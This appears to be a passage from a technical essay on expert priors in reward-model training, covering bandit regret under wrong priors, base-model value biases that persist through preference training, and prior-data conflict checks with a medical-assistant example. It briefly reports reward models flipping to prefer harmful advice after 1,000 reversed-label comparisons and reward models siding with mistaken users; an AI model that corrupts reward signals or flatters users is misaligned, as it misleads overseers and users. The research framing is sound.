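The chance that a user sees style B is about 1 in 26,000 per round, so there is a 68% chance that no user sees it in 10,000 rounds. Style B would still be rare after one trial. If the first user is satisfied, the chance of another trial rises to about 1 in 5,000 per round, and if not, it falls to about 1 in 50,000.

A Beta(1, 9) prior has the same mean and half the weight. Under it, the learner tries style B in 1 round out of 512. The difference between the two priors is easy to miss in an interview, where one physician says "10%, give or take 6.5 points" and the other says "10%, give or take 9 points".

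| Prior for style B | Prior weight | Trials of B needed to raise its estimate to 50% | Chance per round of a first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 20 | 1 in 512 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 40 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Beta(4, 36) | 40 | 80 | 1 in 55 million |

Doubling the prior's weight only doubles the number of trials needed, but it makes the wait for the first trial 51 times as long. Doubling it again multiplies that wait by about another 2,100. Overconfidence therefore causes a much longer delay when the prior controls which data are collected. Correcting the physicians' prior for a 50% hit rate changes it from Beta(2, 18) to roughly Beta(1/3, 3), which raises the chance of trying style B from 1 in 26,000 to about 1 in 33.

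### Regret under a wrong prior

Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. A learner's regret is the expected reward it gives up by not picking the best option in every round. A learner that stays with style A for 10,000 rounds has a regret of 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000 satisfied users. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero.

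Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyze how regret depends on the prior when there are two options and two candidate models of their rewards. If the prior gives the true model a probability of p, the regret of Thompson sampling over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to one. Both bounds assume that no single observation can change the odds between the two models by more than a fixed factor s. The second also requires p to be at least 1 − 1/(8s²).

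For 10,000 rounds and a p of 1%, √(T/p) is 1,000. With a p of 99%, √((1 − p)T) is 10. The hundredfold ratio describes how the bounds scale, and neither figure predicts how many satisfied users the developers will lose. Liu and Li also construct hard cases that match this scaling, which establishes that regret can grow as the prior gets worse. For a p of 1%, one option satisfies 50% of users, and the other satisfies 53.5% under the true model and 46.5% under the false one. They prove that regret in this case is at least 1,000/(168√2), or about four satisfied users, out of a possible 354.

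The proof shows why a bad start is hard to escape. The expected value of 1/p stays constant from round to round, where p is now the probability the learner currently assigns to the true model. In the hard case, 1/p is also the expected wait until the learner next tries the better option. In most long runs, the learner finds the truth and the wait shrinks to about one round. But in a few, early bad luck makes the wait much longer than it was at the start, and the learner gets almost no data that could correct its error.

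Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any number of options and any pair of priors. They imagine that problems come from some true distribution, such as how well new answer styles do across many medical topics, and compare Thompson sampling that uses this distribution as its prior with Thompson sampling that uses a wrong one. The total rewards differ on average by at most

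2H² × TV × B

H is the number of rounds. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst options. H is squared because a wrong prior can lead to a different choice in any of the H rounds, and a run that has diverged can lose up to B in every round.

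With ten rounds, a TV of 0.01 and a B of 1, the wrong prior reduces reward by at most 2 units out of 10. At 50 rounds the bound reaches 50, the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative from there on. It is also uninformative for the physicians' prior for style B if such styles really satisfy 70% of users, because TV is then practically 1. The result is useful for small errors and short runs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the growth with H² is unavoidable in the worst case, but that case has far more options than rounds and a TV well below 1/H.

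*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example, in which the loss per round does not shrink as the number of planned rounds grows. Every option is either safe or risky. Safe options succeed 50% of the time. Half of the risky ones succeed 75% of the time and the other half 25%, but the learner's prior gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of planned rounds. With one safe option, one risky option and 1,000 planned rounds, that probability is one in a million, and Thompson sampling has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever trying the risky option. The risky option has a 50% chance of being 25 percentage points better, so the average loss is about 12.5 points per round, and it would be the same over a million planned rounds.

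However, the prior in this construction becomes more extreme as the planned run gets longer. For a fixed prior that rules nothing out, classical results guarantee that the average loss eventually fades. Cai and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible, because the classical results hold the problem fixed as the run grows, while the worst-case results let the problem change with it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, add that the standard guarantees assume diffuse priors, which ensure that the learner tries every option often enough. Developers have a fixed budget for comparisons, so data collection may end before the loss fades.

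Some simulation results are more favorable. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested four families of priors, including heavy-tailed and asymmetric ones, and the average loss declined under all of them. But a prior with the wrong shape is a less serious problem than one that confidently places the truth far out in its tail.

An option with a prior probability below 1/T of being best gets less than one trial on average over T rounds. This screening does harm when the experts are wrong, but it also makes the prior useful when they are right. With 1,000 answer styles and 10,000 rounds, the upper limit that Cai and colleagues derive for the average loss per round is 0.59. If a correct prior narrows the field to ten candidates, the limit drops to 0.16. A prior that never screened anything out would be safe, but it would give up most of this reduction.

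### How far this carries over to language models

The mechanism in the bandit results carries over to language models, but the numbers don't, partly because answers share features. In the example, users' opinions of style A could not change the estimate for style B. But if a neural reward model learns from other comparisons that users like being consulted, it might raise its score for style B without ever seeing it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that when options are related in a known way, even a greedy learner can succeed if, roughly, learning a worse option's true average reward is enough to reveal that it isn't the best. If this condition fails, the greedy learner can keep losing reward at a constant rate. Developers of a language model have no practical way to check the condition. Generalization can also spread the experts' low score for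 style B to similar styles, which then disappear from the data too.

Shared structure helps only if the reward model represents it correctly. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two options when none of the models it considers is true, as happens when experts leave out a feature. In what the paper calls the self-confirming case, the learner eventually settles on one option permanently, and which one depends on chance. Two teams with the same prior and the same kind of users could then reach opposite conclusions, each supported by its own data.

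Unlike a greedy learner, a language model also chooses its outputs with some randomness. A system that wrote style B in 5% of its answers before reward training will probably still write it occasionally after a light first round, and raters' preferences may then make it more common again. This protection weakens with every round, because each one starts from the result of the last. It also depends on β, as the factor of 22,000 illustrates.

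Most projects also don't update after every comparison. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, note that preferences typically arrive in fixed batches, which developers then use to train a reward model that guides later learning. If developers collect all the data in one batch before reward training, the expert prior can't affect which answers raters see unless developers use it to choose the pairs. It can affect them once a second batch comes from a system trained on the first reward model. With few batches, the sampling method also matters, because a developer who draws one reward function from the posterior for each of ten batches gets only ten chances of 1 in 26,000 each, however many answers each batch contains.

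### Safeguards and their price

The most direct safeguard is to reserve a share of comparisons and choose their contents without regard to the prior. Suppose the developers show style B in 5% of rounds, so that 40 users have seen it after 800 rounds. If the physicians were right and it satisfies 10% of users, 16 fewer users will have been satisfied because of the test. If it satisfies 70%, there is a more than 99% chance that over half of the 40 will be satisfied, and switching to style B would then satisfy 1,840 more users over the rest of a 10,000-round run. The developers should judge the 40 results without the physicians' prior, because including it would pull a 70% result down to about 50%.

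Under the physicians' prior, Beta(2, 18), this test is not worth running, because its expected gain over the rest of the run is about 0.01 satisfied users, against a loss of 16. Under the corrected prior, Beta(1/3, 3), the expected gain is up to about 30, roughly twice the loss. Developers therefore can't use the prior they want to check to decide whether to explore. The argument for a reserved share comes from outside evidence about how often experts are wrong, such as their hit rates on seed questions.

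Some of the answers that experts condemned could hurt people, so developers shouldn't test them by showing them to patients. Paid raters can compare them instead. At the half hour per comparison that Geng and colleagues report, 40 comparisons take 20 hours of a physician's time. Raters can't detect harms that appear only later, so the comparisons won't show whether the experts were right if they objected because of such harms.

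A purely random reserve may also miss style B. If 1% of the answers it is drawn from are in that style, a reserve of 500 will include about five. It is better to list the styles that the experts marked down, request a set number of answers in each, and leave part of the reserve random for styles that nobody listed.

Simchowitz and colleagues use reserved trials to learn the prior itself. Across many related tasks, their algorithm makes some of its early-task choices on a preset or random schedule, then uses the results to estimate the prior for later tasks. For Beta priors, the number of tasks their guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of options. If the options' rewards are correlated and follow bell curves, it grows with the fourth power, so doubling the options would require 16 times as many tasks.

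Random trials are inefficient when the prior is already good. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with ten options and 500 rounds, using a predictive model trained on data from earlier tasks. A learner that followed the model's best guess 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise had clearly higher regret than a version of Thompson sampling with the same model. Developers can limit this loss by reserving fewer random trials for a style once its results match the experts' views.

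Developers can also show raters answers from another team's model, which may still use styles the prior penalizes. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) considers two Thompson samplers whose priors differ in accuracy, and suggests that sharing data lets the one with the worse prior correct it faster. But other models may have the same gaps, particularly if their developers consulted similar experts or started from the same pretrained model. Their answers also differ in more than style. If the only examples of style B come from a weaker model, raters may reject them for their medical errors, and the reward model will seem to confirm that users dislike questions.

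Exploration bonuses encourage a system to try answers the reward model is uncertain about by adding to their scores, but they can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Li and Yan analyze a method whose bonus depends on how uncertain an answer's score is relative to a fixed reference. Their example has three possible answers, and the reference consists mostly or entirely of the best one. If early comparisons leave out the best answer, the other two keep receiving the bonus. The system then compares those two with each other, which doesn't reduce their uncertainty relative to the best. There is at least a 16% chance that the system stays well below the best achievable performance for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/β. With a maximum reward of 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and 240 million when it is 0.05.

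Always comparing a new answer with one from a fixed reference system can also fail. If the reference is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare answers from the two most recent versions of the system and measure uncertainty relative to the latest. They prove that regret then grows much more slowly, roughly with √T when β is close to zero. However, the proof covers only a setting without prompts, and the bound includes the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model.

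A bonus also can't help much if the prior leaves little uncertainty to reward. The 95th percentile of Beta(2, 18) is about 23%, so a learner that optimistically used that figure for style B would still choose style A, which is at 50%.

Posterior sampling can also start from biased data instead of a stated prior. PSPL, a method from Agnihotri and colleagues, begins with old comparisons by a rater who may be careless or poorly informed. One parameter describes how consistently the rater applies their own view of the reward, and another describes how close that view is to the truth. The learner uses both to turn the old comparisons into a prior. In each later round, it draws two reward functions from the posterior, works out the best behavior under each, and asks the rater to compare the results. PSPL outperformed existing methods in simulated control tasks and image generation, and giving the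 learner information about the original rater's competence substantially improved its final behavior.

The parameter for the rater's knowledge prevents a large number of old comparisons from counting as certain knowledge of the true reward, so it could do the same for a physician panel's judgments. But someone has to set the parameter. If developers overstate the panel's knowledge, the prior will again be too narrow, and drawing two reward functions in each round instead of one will raise the chance of testing style B only from 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 13,000.

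## How much preference data it takes to undo an inherited bias

A reward model also has a prior that nobody elicited, because it starts from a language model that already favors some words and ideas over others. This prior has no stated weight, but several research groups have measured how much of it remains after training on preference data.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts the text into a list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next. A reward model replaces this last layer with one that outputs a single number, as Puri and Prakash (2026) describe in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. The layers beneath it still come from the language model, along with whatever they have learned about what people praise.

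### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, exposed these leanings by asking ten public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma. A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The method has known distortions, since scores depend on how the question is framed and the models overrate common tokens.

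In January 2026, Christian and colleagues measured this by asking ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words from a psychologists' dictionary. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On the questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

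The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama-based models also favored agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with five and none for Gemma-based ones.

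The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests a difference in values, because a model that gave some words high scores in any context would have ranked them highly both times. Christian and colleagues also tested words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, but the differences for those words did not reverse, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

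Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed to the difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to these words before reward-model training, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

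### Training on identical comparisons

To see whether preference data would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. In one experiment, they used about 77,000 comparisons from a public collection called Skywork and tested the models after every 1,000 updates. The gap narrowed over the first four tests, then stabilized about a third of the way through training, before the first pass through the data ended. A second pass did not close it.

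Christian and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data reduced the gap, and they conclude that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The badly wrong Beta(80, 20) prior took only 300 comparisons to reverse, but every one of those addressed the exact question the prior was about.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. First, a reward model built on Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its gap with the other two did not close at the largest data size, and in the Skywork experiment it did not narrow at all. Second, public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly on agency and communion, even though their developers had trained them on a mixture of 632,000 comparisons and then on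 the Skywork data.

The estimate of 100,000 has other weaknesses. It rests on one question and two dimensions of value, and the runs with smaller datasets also trained for fewer updates. With two passes and 16 comparisons per update, the run with 13,000 comparisons ended after about 1,600 updates, and the one with 106,000 ended after about 13,000 updates. In the Skywork experiment, the gap was still narrowing at 1,600 updates, so the smallest run may have stopped before its data had their full effect.

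A closed gap wouldn't prove that the bias was gone either, because the experiment compares two reward models with each other, not with what people want. If Llama and Gemma learned the same bias from similar web text, the gap would be zero from the start.

### Other evidence that the base model matters

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They described situations such as someone asking how a cake tasted, gave the speaker's true opinion in stars, and had language models choose among eight replies. They used these choices to infer how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and conveying a particular balance of the two. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model in all eight combinations of model, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The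 largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted the inferred weights, but differences between the base models generally persisted.

The one exception was PPO, an algorithm that trains a language model on a reward model's scores. With PPO, all four combinations came to convey a similar balance of information and kindness, possibly because they shared a reward model. Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might have reduced the differences between the base models.

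The single-word format is a more serious concern. Reward models normally learn from comparisons of full answers, so one-word answers are probably barely covered by the training data or fall outside it, where inherited associations should have the most influence. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns in longer token sequences, but they had searched for the sequences with extreme scores, which are also unlike ordinary answers.

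Tests on complete answers also show effects of the base model, though some are small. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model, even after separating them by training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models built with the same training pipeline on different base models. On questions the reward model could otherwise get right, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer 31% of the time, and the Qwen version of the same size did so 24% of the time. According to Puri and Prakash, both had been trained on 26 million curated comparisons.

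These studies compare models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides their pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) isolates the effect of that text more directly. Its researchers added more discussion of well-behaved AI to one model's pretraining data, then gave it the same later training as a model without the addition. In one test setting, the model with the added text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other. Inherited tendencies can therefore help as well as harm, so removing all of them would not be a sensible goal.

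### Relevant comparisons and irrelevant ones

The bias may have persisted in the controlled experiments because few of the comparisons had anything to do with agency or communion. Low-rank adaptation is a less likely explanation, but it could account for some of the persistence. It trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so the reward model might be unable to move far from its base.

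*Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the Skywork data, describes choosing the comparisons to target important abilities such as math and code. *RM-R1* (2025) lists 29,682 comparisons about reasoning, 8,504 designed to counter a bias toward length, and 6,709 about safety. These three groups make up more than half of the collection. A rater's preference for a correct proof over a faulty one gives no evidence about whether freedom matters more than love.

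*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by training all the parameters of language models. In two standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance on topics such as immigration and differed mainly in style. Training on these datasets mostly didn't change the models' stances, although on climate change two of the three algorithms raised support by 20 and 27 percentage points.

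The researchers then created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favored support, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, increased the model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the labels favored opposition, to which the model had initially assigned low probability, DPO moved it only partway toward that position. PPO produced almost no change in either direction, probably because it penalizes departures from the starting model. Its reward model may have learned the new preference even though the language model's answers barely changed.

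The clearest evidence about reward models comes from Puri and Prakash. They started with two reward models that had been trained on 26 million comparisons and always preferred sound advice to harmful advice in their tests. They then trained the models further on only 1,000 comparisons from a single subject, with the labels reversed. Afterward, the models preferred the harmful advice in at least 87% of 799 test pairs. The change spread to seven subjects that the new data had not covered, and it occurred whether they used low-rank adaptation or trained all the parameters.

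Their low-rank setup used the same rank, learning rate and batch size as Christian and colleagues did, and 1,000 comparisons amounted to only about 63 updates. The two experiments aren't exactly matched, because their models were larger and a scaling rule strengthened the effect of the added parameters. Still, low-rank adaptation alone doesn't prevent a reward model from changing its preferences quickly.

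This experiment also shows why an inherited prior has no single prior weight. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model scored sound advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 10^16 to 1, yet 1,000 comparisons reversed the preference. A reward model's confidence in a preference does not reliably indicate how much data is needed to change it, partly because the loss produces the largest gradients for labels to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

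The number of comparisons needed depends on how many of them bear on the preference. Nobody has counted the relevant ones, but if, for illustration, one general comparison in 100 touched on agency or communion, a set of 100,000 would contain only 1,000 relevant comparisons. It could then have an effect similar to that of 1,000 targeted ones.

The training method and the balance of labels also matter. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models political leanings ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to remove them. A second round of training on example answers, split about equally between the two parties, removed the leaning whatever its initial direction or strength. DPO with balanced data barely changed the leaning, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing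 labels. For some initial leanings, training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, could not restore balance with any mix of data.

DPO probably gave this result because it measures preferences relative to the starting model. An even split between two answers then implies that the model should stay where it is. An ordinary reward model has no such reference, so an even split should pull the two scores together. But the pull may be weaker on questions the data don't cover. When Liu and colleagues trained models that started out roughly neutral, the mix of opinions had a smaller effect on such questions, and the effect leveled off once one side supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

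The gap may also have survived 632,000 comparisons because training used the starting model as a reference. Those reward models used a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which keeps the layer that predicts words and trains it alongside the reward. Some versions of this extra training use the starting model as a reference. The extra training is meant to preserve what the language model already knows, but it may also preserve the model's values. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility and call for targeted experiments, so the result shouldn't be taken as the amount of data that ordinary training requires.

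### What carries over to expert priors

Priors from experts and language models persist where the preference data include no relevant comparisons. Weakening a prior from Beta(80, 20) to Beta(8, 2) reduces the number of comparisons needed to correct it, but the estimate stays at 80% until the first relevant comparison arrives.

For the medical assistant, this favors a small set of targeted comparisons over a large general one. If the developers suspect that the base model undervalues a patient's independence, they could write pairs of answers with the same medical content, where one leaves the decision to the patient and the other urges involving the family. At half an hour per comparison, 1,000 such pairs would take physicians 500 hours, a hundredth of the time 100,000 general comparisons would take. The pairs should cover many kinds of medical decisions, because the training may have less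 effect on any kind they leave out. The developers should also check the result with more than one test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models in depth, and the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

An elicited prior is easier to manage because its weight is known. Developers can halve n0 or refit the reward model without the prior, and see which scores change. A language model's values have no such setting, and switching to another base model replaces one unstated prior with another. Some inherited biases can be removed by editing the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues found the direction in an older reward model's internal numbers that separated long answers from short ones. Subtracting it greatly reduced the model's bias toward length without new preference data.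 The same method could not stop reward models from siding with mistaken users without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

However, an expert prior can be more rigid than an inherited one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a rubric-based reward model in which preference data determine the relative weights of the criteria but can't reverse their intended direction. The researchers deliberately biased the labels on hiring decisions in their experiments, and this kind of restriction limits how far such labels can distort the reward. It would also protect a criterion whose direction the experts got wrong. No number of comparisons could reverse that criterion until the developers removed the restriction, whereas a thousand targeted comparisons could reverse a preference in Puri and Prakash's neural reward models.

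## Testing the prior against the data and loosening it

Because an elicited prior has a known weight, developers can calculate how surprising any result would be if the experts were right. A very surprising result indicates prior-data conflict. In the running example, the physicians expect 80% of users to prefer the detailed answer, which the developers encode as Beta(80, 20). Suppose users then choose the detailed answer in only 20 of the first 50 comparisons.

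### Measuring the surprise

The usual first check comes from the statistician George Box, who proposed it in 1980. It divides the distance between the data and the prior by the spread to expect from the experts' uncertainty and sampling error together:

z = |data estimate − prior mean| / √(prior standard deviation² + standard error²)

The physicians' prior has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The data give an estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.069. The combined standard error is 0.080, so the estimate is five standard errors below the prior mean. Box's prior predictive p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from the prior mean if the prior is right, is about 1 in 1.8 million.

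The formula assumes bell curves, so it can be badly misleading in small samples. If the first three users all choose the detailed answer, the observed share is 100% and its estimated standard error is zero. The formula then puts the result five standard errors from the prior, even though three out of three is the most likely outcome under Beta(80, 20), with a probability of 52%. *Prior-Data Conflict Diagnostics* (Penn, 2026) describes an exact version that avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities, under the prior, of every outcome no more likely than the observed one. For 20 choices out of 50, the exact p-value is about 1 in 1.1 million.

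Penn's software classifies a p-value between 0.0027 and 0.05 as mild conflict and anything lower as severe. A value above 0.05 doesn't show that the experts were right, because the check often misses moderate errors. If the true share is 70%, a Beta(80, 20) prior makes an estimate from 100 comparisons worse than it would be with no prior, yet the exact check would detect the conflict only 37% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, it would detect the conflict nearly 90% of the time, but the prior would then shift the estimate by less than one percentage point. A team that tests 100 sound priors at the 0.05 level should also expect up to five false alarms.

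Running more checks doesn't necessarily add evidence. In *bayprior*, Penn (2026) lists five measures of conflict and points out that, under the bell-curve approximation, all five depend on the distance between prior and data relative to their spreads. If all five indicate a conflict, they may therefore be detecting the same discrepancy.

### Two further checks

The data agreement criterion (DAC), which Bousquet proposed in 2008, tests whether the expert prior is further from the data than an uninformative prior is. Lek and Van De Schoot (2019), in *How the Choice of Distance Measure Influences the Detection of Prior-Data Conflict*, explain the calculation. The analyst combines the data with the uninformative prior to get a reference posterior, then measures how far each prior is from it, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The DAC is the expert prior's distance divided by the uninformative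 prior's distance, and a value above 1 indicates conflict. With a uniform prior as the benchmark, 20 choices out of 50 give a DAC of about 26.

The criterion is easy to read, but it can also flag an expert for being more certain than a small sample justifies. If 8 of the first 10 users choose the detailed answer, the data match the physicians' guess exactly, but the DAC is about 4. If 40 of 50 do, the proportion is the same, but the DAC falls to 0.1. A high DAC early in data collection may therefore not mean that the physicians guessed wrong.

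Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, compare the expert prior with its posterior. They measure how much the data changed the prior, then calculate the probability of a change at least that large if the prior were right. In the running example, that probability is again about 1 in 1.1 million, because only a result of 20 or fewer choices of the detailed answer would change the prior that much.

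The method of Nott and colleagues is more useful when a prior has several parts. Suppose the physicians estimate an overall preference for detail and a range for how much that preference varies between medical topics. A hierarchical version of the check tests the two parts separately, so the developers might find that the overall estimate is sound but that the preference varies far more between topics than the physicians expected.

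Lek and Van De Schoot compared the DAC with the check of Nott and colleagues in a simulation with a true share of 50%, samples of 50 to 200 observations, and prior weights from 10 to 200. Across 12 distance measures, the DAC's result often depended on the measure, while the check of Nott and colleagues gave similar results with 11 of them. Lek and Van De Schoot also warn that the latter check can pass a bad prior when the sample is small, because it allows for sampling error. The simulation covered only one type of problem, but it supports basing the decision on Box's check or that of Nott and colleagues and using the DAC as a supplement.

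A neural reward model has no single parameter for detail, so developers need to define the test in terms of choices. They can prepare pairs of responses that differ only in how detailed they are, record how often experts predict users will choose the more detailed one, and compare that with how often users do.

### Priors that give way

A prior can also allow for the experts being wrong. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, distinguishes static from dynamic discounting. Static discounting reduces the prior's weight by a fixed amount regardless of the data, while dynamic discounting reduces it more when the prior and the data disagree.

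A power prior raises the prior information to a fixed power between 0 and 1, which in the running example means multiplying the imagined comparisons by that number. A factor of 0.1 turns Beta(80, 20) into Beta(8, 2). This is simple and limits the damage from a bad guess, but here it discards 90% of the prior's weight even when the experts are right.

A heavy-tailed prior has less influence when the data conflict strongly with the experts' guess. It looks much like a bell curve near the guess but gives distant values more probability. With an ordinary bell curve, the pull toward the guess keeps growing with distance, so a serious conflict leads to a compromise that neither the experts nor the data support. With a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, the pull eventually weakens. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, finds that a Student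 t with four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how heavy the tails are) balances similarity to the bell curve with the ability to let conflicting data prevail.

On the scale of Bradley–Terry score differences, the physicians' guess for users' preference for detail is 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The data alone give an estimate of −0.41, with a standard error of 0.29. With a normal prior, the combined estimate is that about 65% of users prefer detail. A Student t prior with the same center and scale, and four degrees of freedom, gives 46%, much closer to the observed 40%.

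Gagnon finds that a heavy-tailed prior can still pull the estimate a long way toward the wrong value when the prior and the data conflict only moderately. Gagnon also finds that a Student t prior doesn't give way to the data if the expert's stated range is extremely narrow, because shrinking the scale shrinks the tails too. Developers should therefore correct the experts' overconfidence before adding heavy tails. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review 50 years of work on such priors and warn that the proofs don't extend to models as complex as those used in practice. Developers would therefore need to test these priors directly in a neural reward model.

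### A mixture with a uniform prior

A mixture prior combines the expert prior with a vague alternative. Suppose the developers give 80% of the weight to Beta(80, 20) and 20% to a uniform distribution, under which every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under the FDA guidance, each weight is interpreted as the probability that its source applies, so the developers are allowing a 20% chance that the physicians' forecast does not apply here.

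Bayes' rule updates the weights as well as the two distributions:

new odds on the expert prior = old odds × P(data | expert prior) / P(data | uniform prior)

The old odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the expert prior, Beta(80, 20). That prior gives 20 choices out of 50 a probability of about 0.0000006, while the uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 50 a probability of 1/51. The new odds are therefore about 0.00012 to 1, which leaves the expert prior with about 1/8,000 of the weight. The estimated share falls to 0.40, compared with 0.67 under Beta(80, 20) alone.

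Developers can work out these responses before collecting data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) does so for animal studies, where the historical data begin to lose weight once the new control group has seven findings. In the running example, the expert prior gains weight if between 34 and 46 of the 50 users choose the detailed answer. It no longer holds most of the weight if 30 or fewer do, or 48 or more. The physicians can review these limits in advance and say whether such results would change their minds.

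When the experts are right, the flexibility reduces the benefit of the prior. The table shows how many comparisons an estimate without a prior would need to match the mean squared error of each prior combined with 50 comparisons. A figure below 50 means the prior made the estimate worse.

| True share preferring detail | Beta(80, 20) | 80% Beta(80, 20), 20% uniform | Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
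| 80% | 450 | about 280 | 72 |
| 70% | 43 | 44 | 66 |
| 60% | 13 | 25 | 54 |
| 40% | 3 | 50 | 31 |

If the physicians are exactly right, the mixture loses more than a third of the plain prior's benefit but is still far better than no prior. If they are wrong by 40 points, it does almost no harm. It works worst for moderate errors. At a true share of 60%, many samples are close enough to the physicians' guess for the expert prior to keep much of its influence, and the result is only as accurate as one from 25 comparisons. Beta(8, 2) works best for errors of this size.

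Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, so moderate errors are probably common. The developers should therefore first correct the expert prior's weight for overconfidence, then mix that prior with the uniform prior to protect against larger mistakes.

### Choosing the mixture

The vague component of a mixture prior can be too wide. A share must lie between 0 and 100%, but a score difference can take any value, so the developers have to choose the component's width. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) show in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that a very wide component can let the expert prior dominate, however badly it conflicts with the data. This is a form of Lindley's paradox. A distribution spread over a huge range gives any particular result a tiny probability, so even a poor expert forecast looks better by comparison.

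Suppose the developers repeat the 80–20 mixture on the scale of score differences, with a vague component centered on zero. If that component has a standard deviation of 2, the same 50 comparisons leave the expert prior with about 1/2,800 of the weight. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the expert prior keeps 15%, and with a million, it keeps more than 99%. Developers who set a very large standard deviation as a precaution would therefore disable the safeguard. Ratta and colleagues show that a wide component can work if the developers choose its weight and variance together, giving it more weight as it gets wider.

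Researchers also disagree about who should set the weights. In *Avoiding prior–data conflict in regression models via mixture priors*, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2022) note that earlier work suggested giving the informative prior a weight of 0.7 or 0.9, or basing the weight on the team's confidence. They object that this uses one subjective choice to correct another. Their method gives the vague prior the smallest weight that raises the mixture's conflict p-value to a chosen threshold. For 20 choices out of 50 and a threshold of 0.05, that weight is about 12%.

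Their rule removes an arbitrary number, but it uses the same data to choose the prior and to update it. Someone must also still choose the threshold. For a reward model, a weight fixed before data collection is easier to defend, since the mixture will shift toward the vague component anyway if the prior and the data conflict severely.

### Conflict between two models

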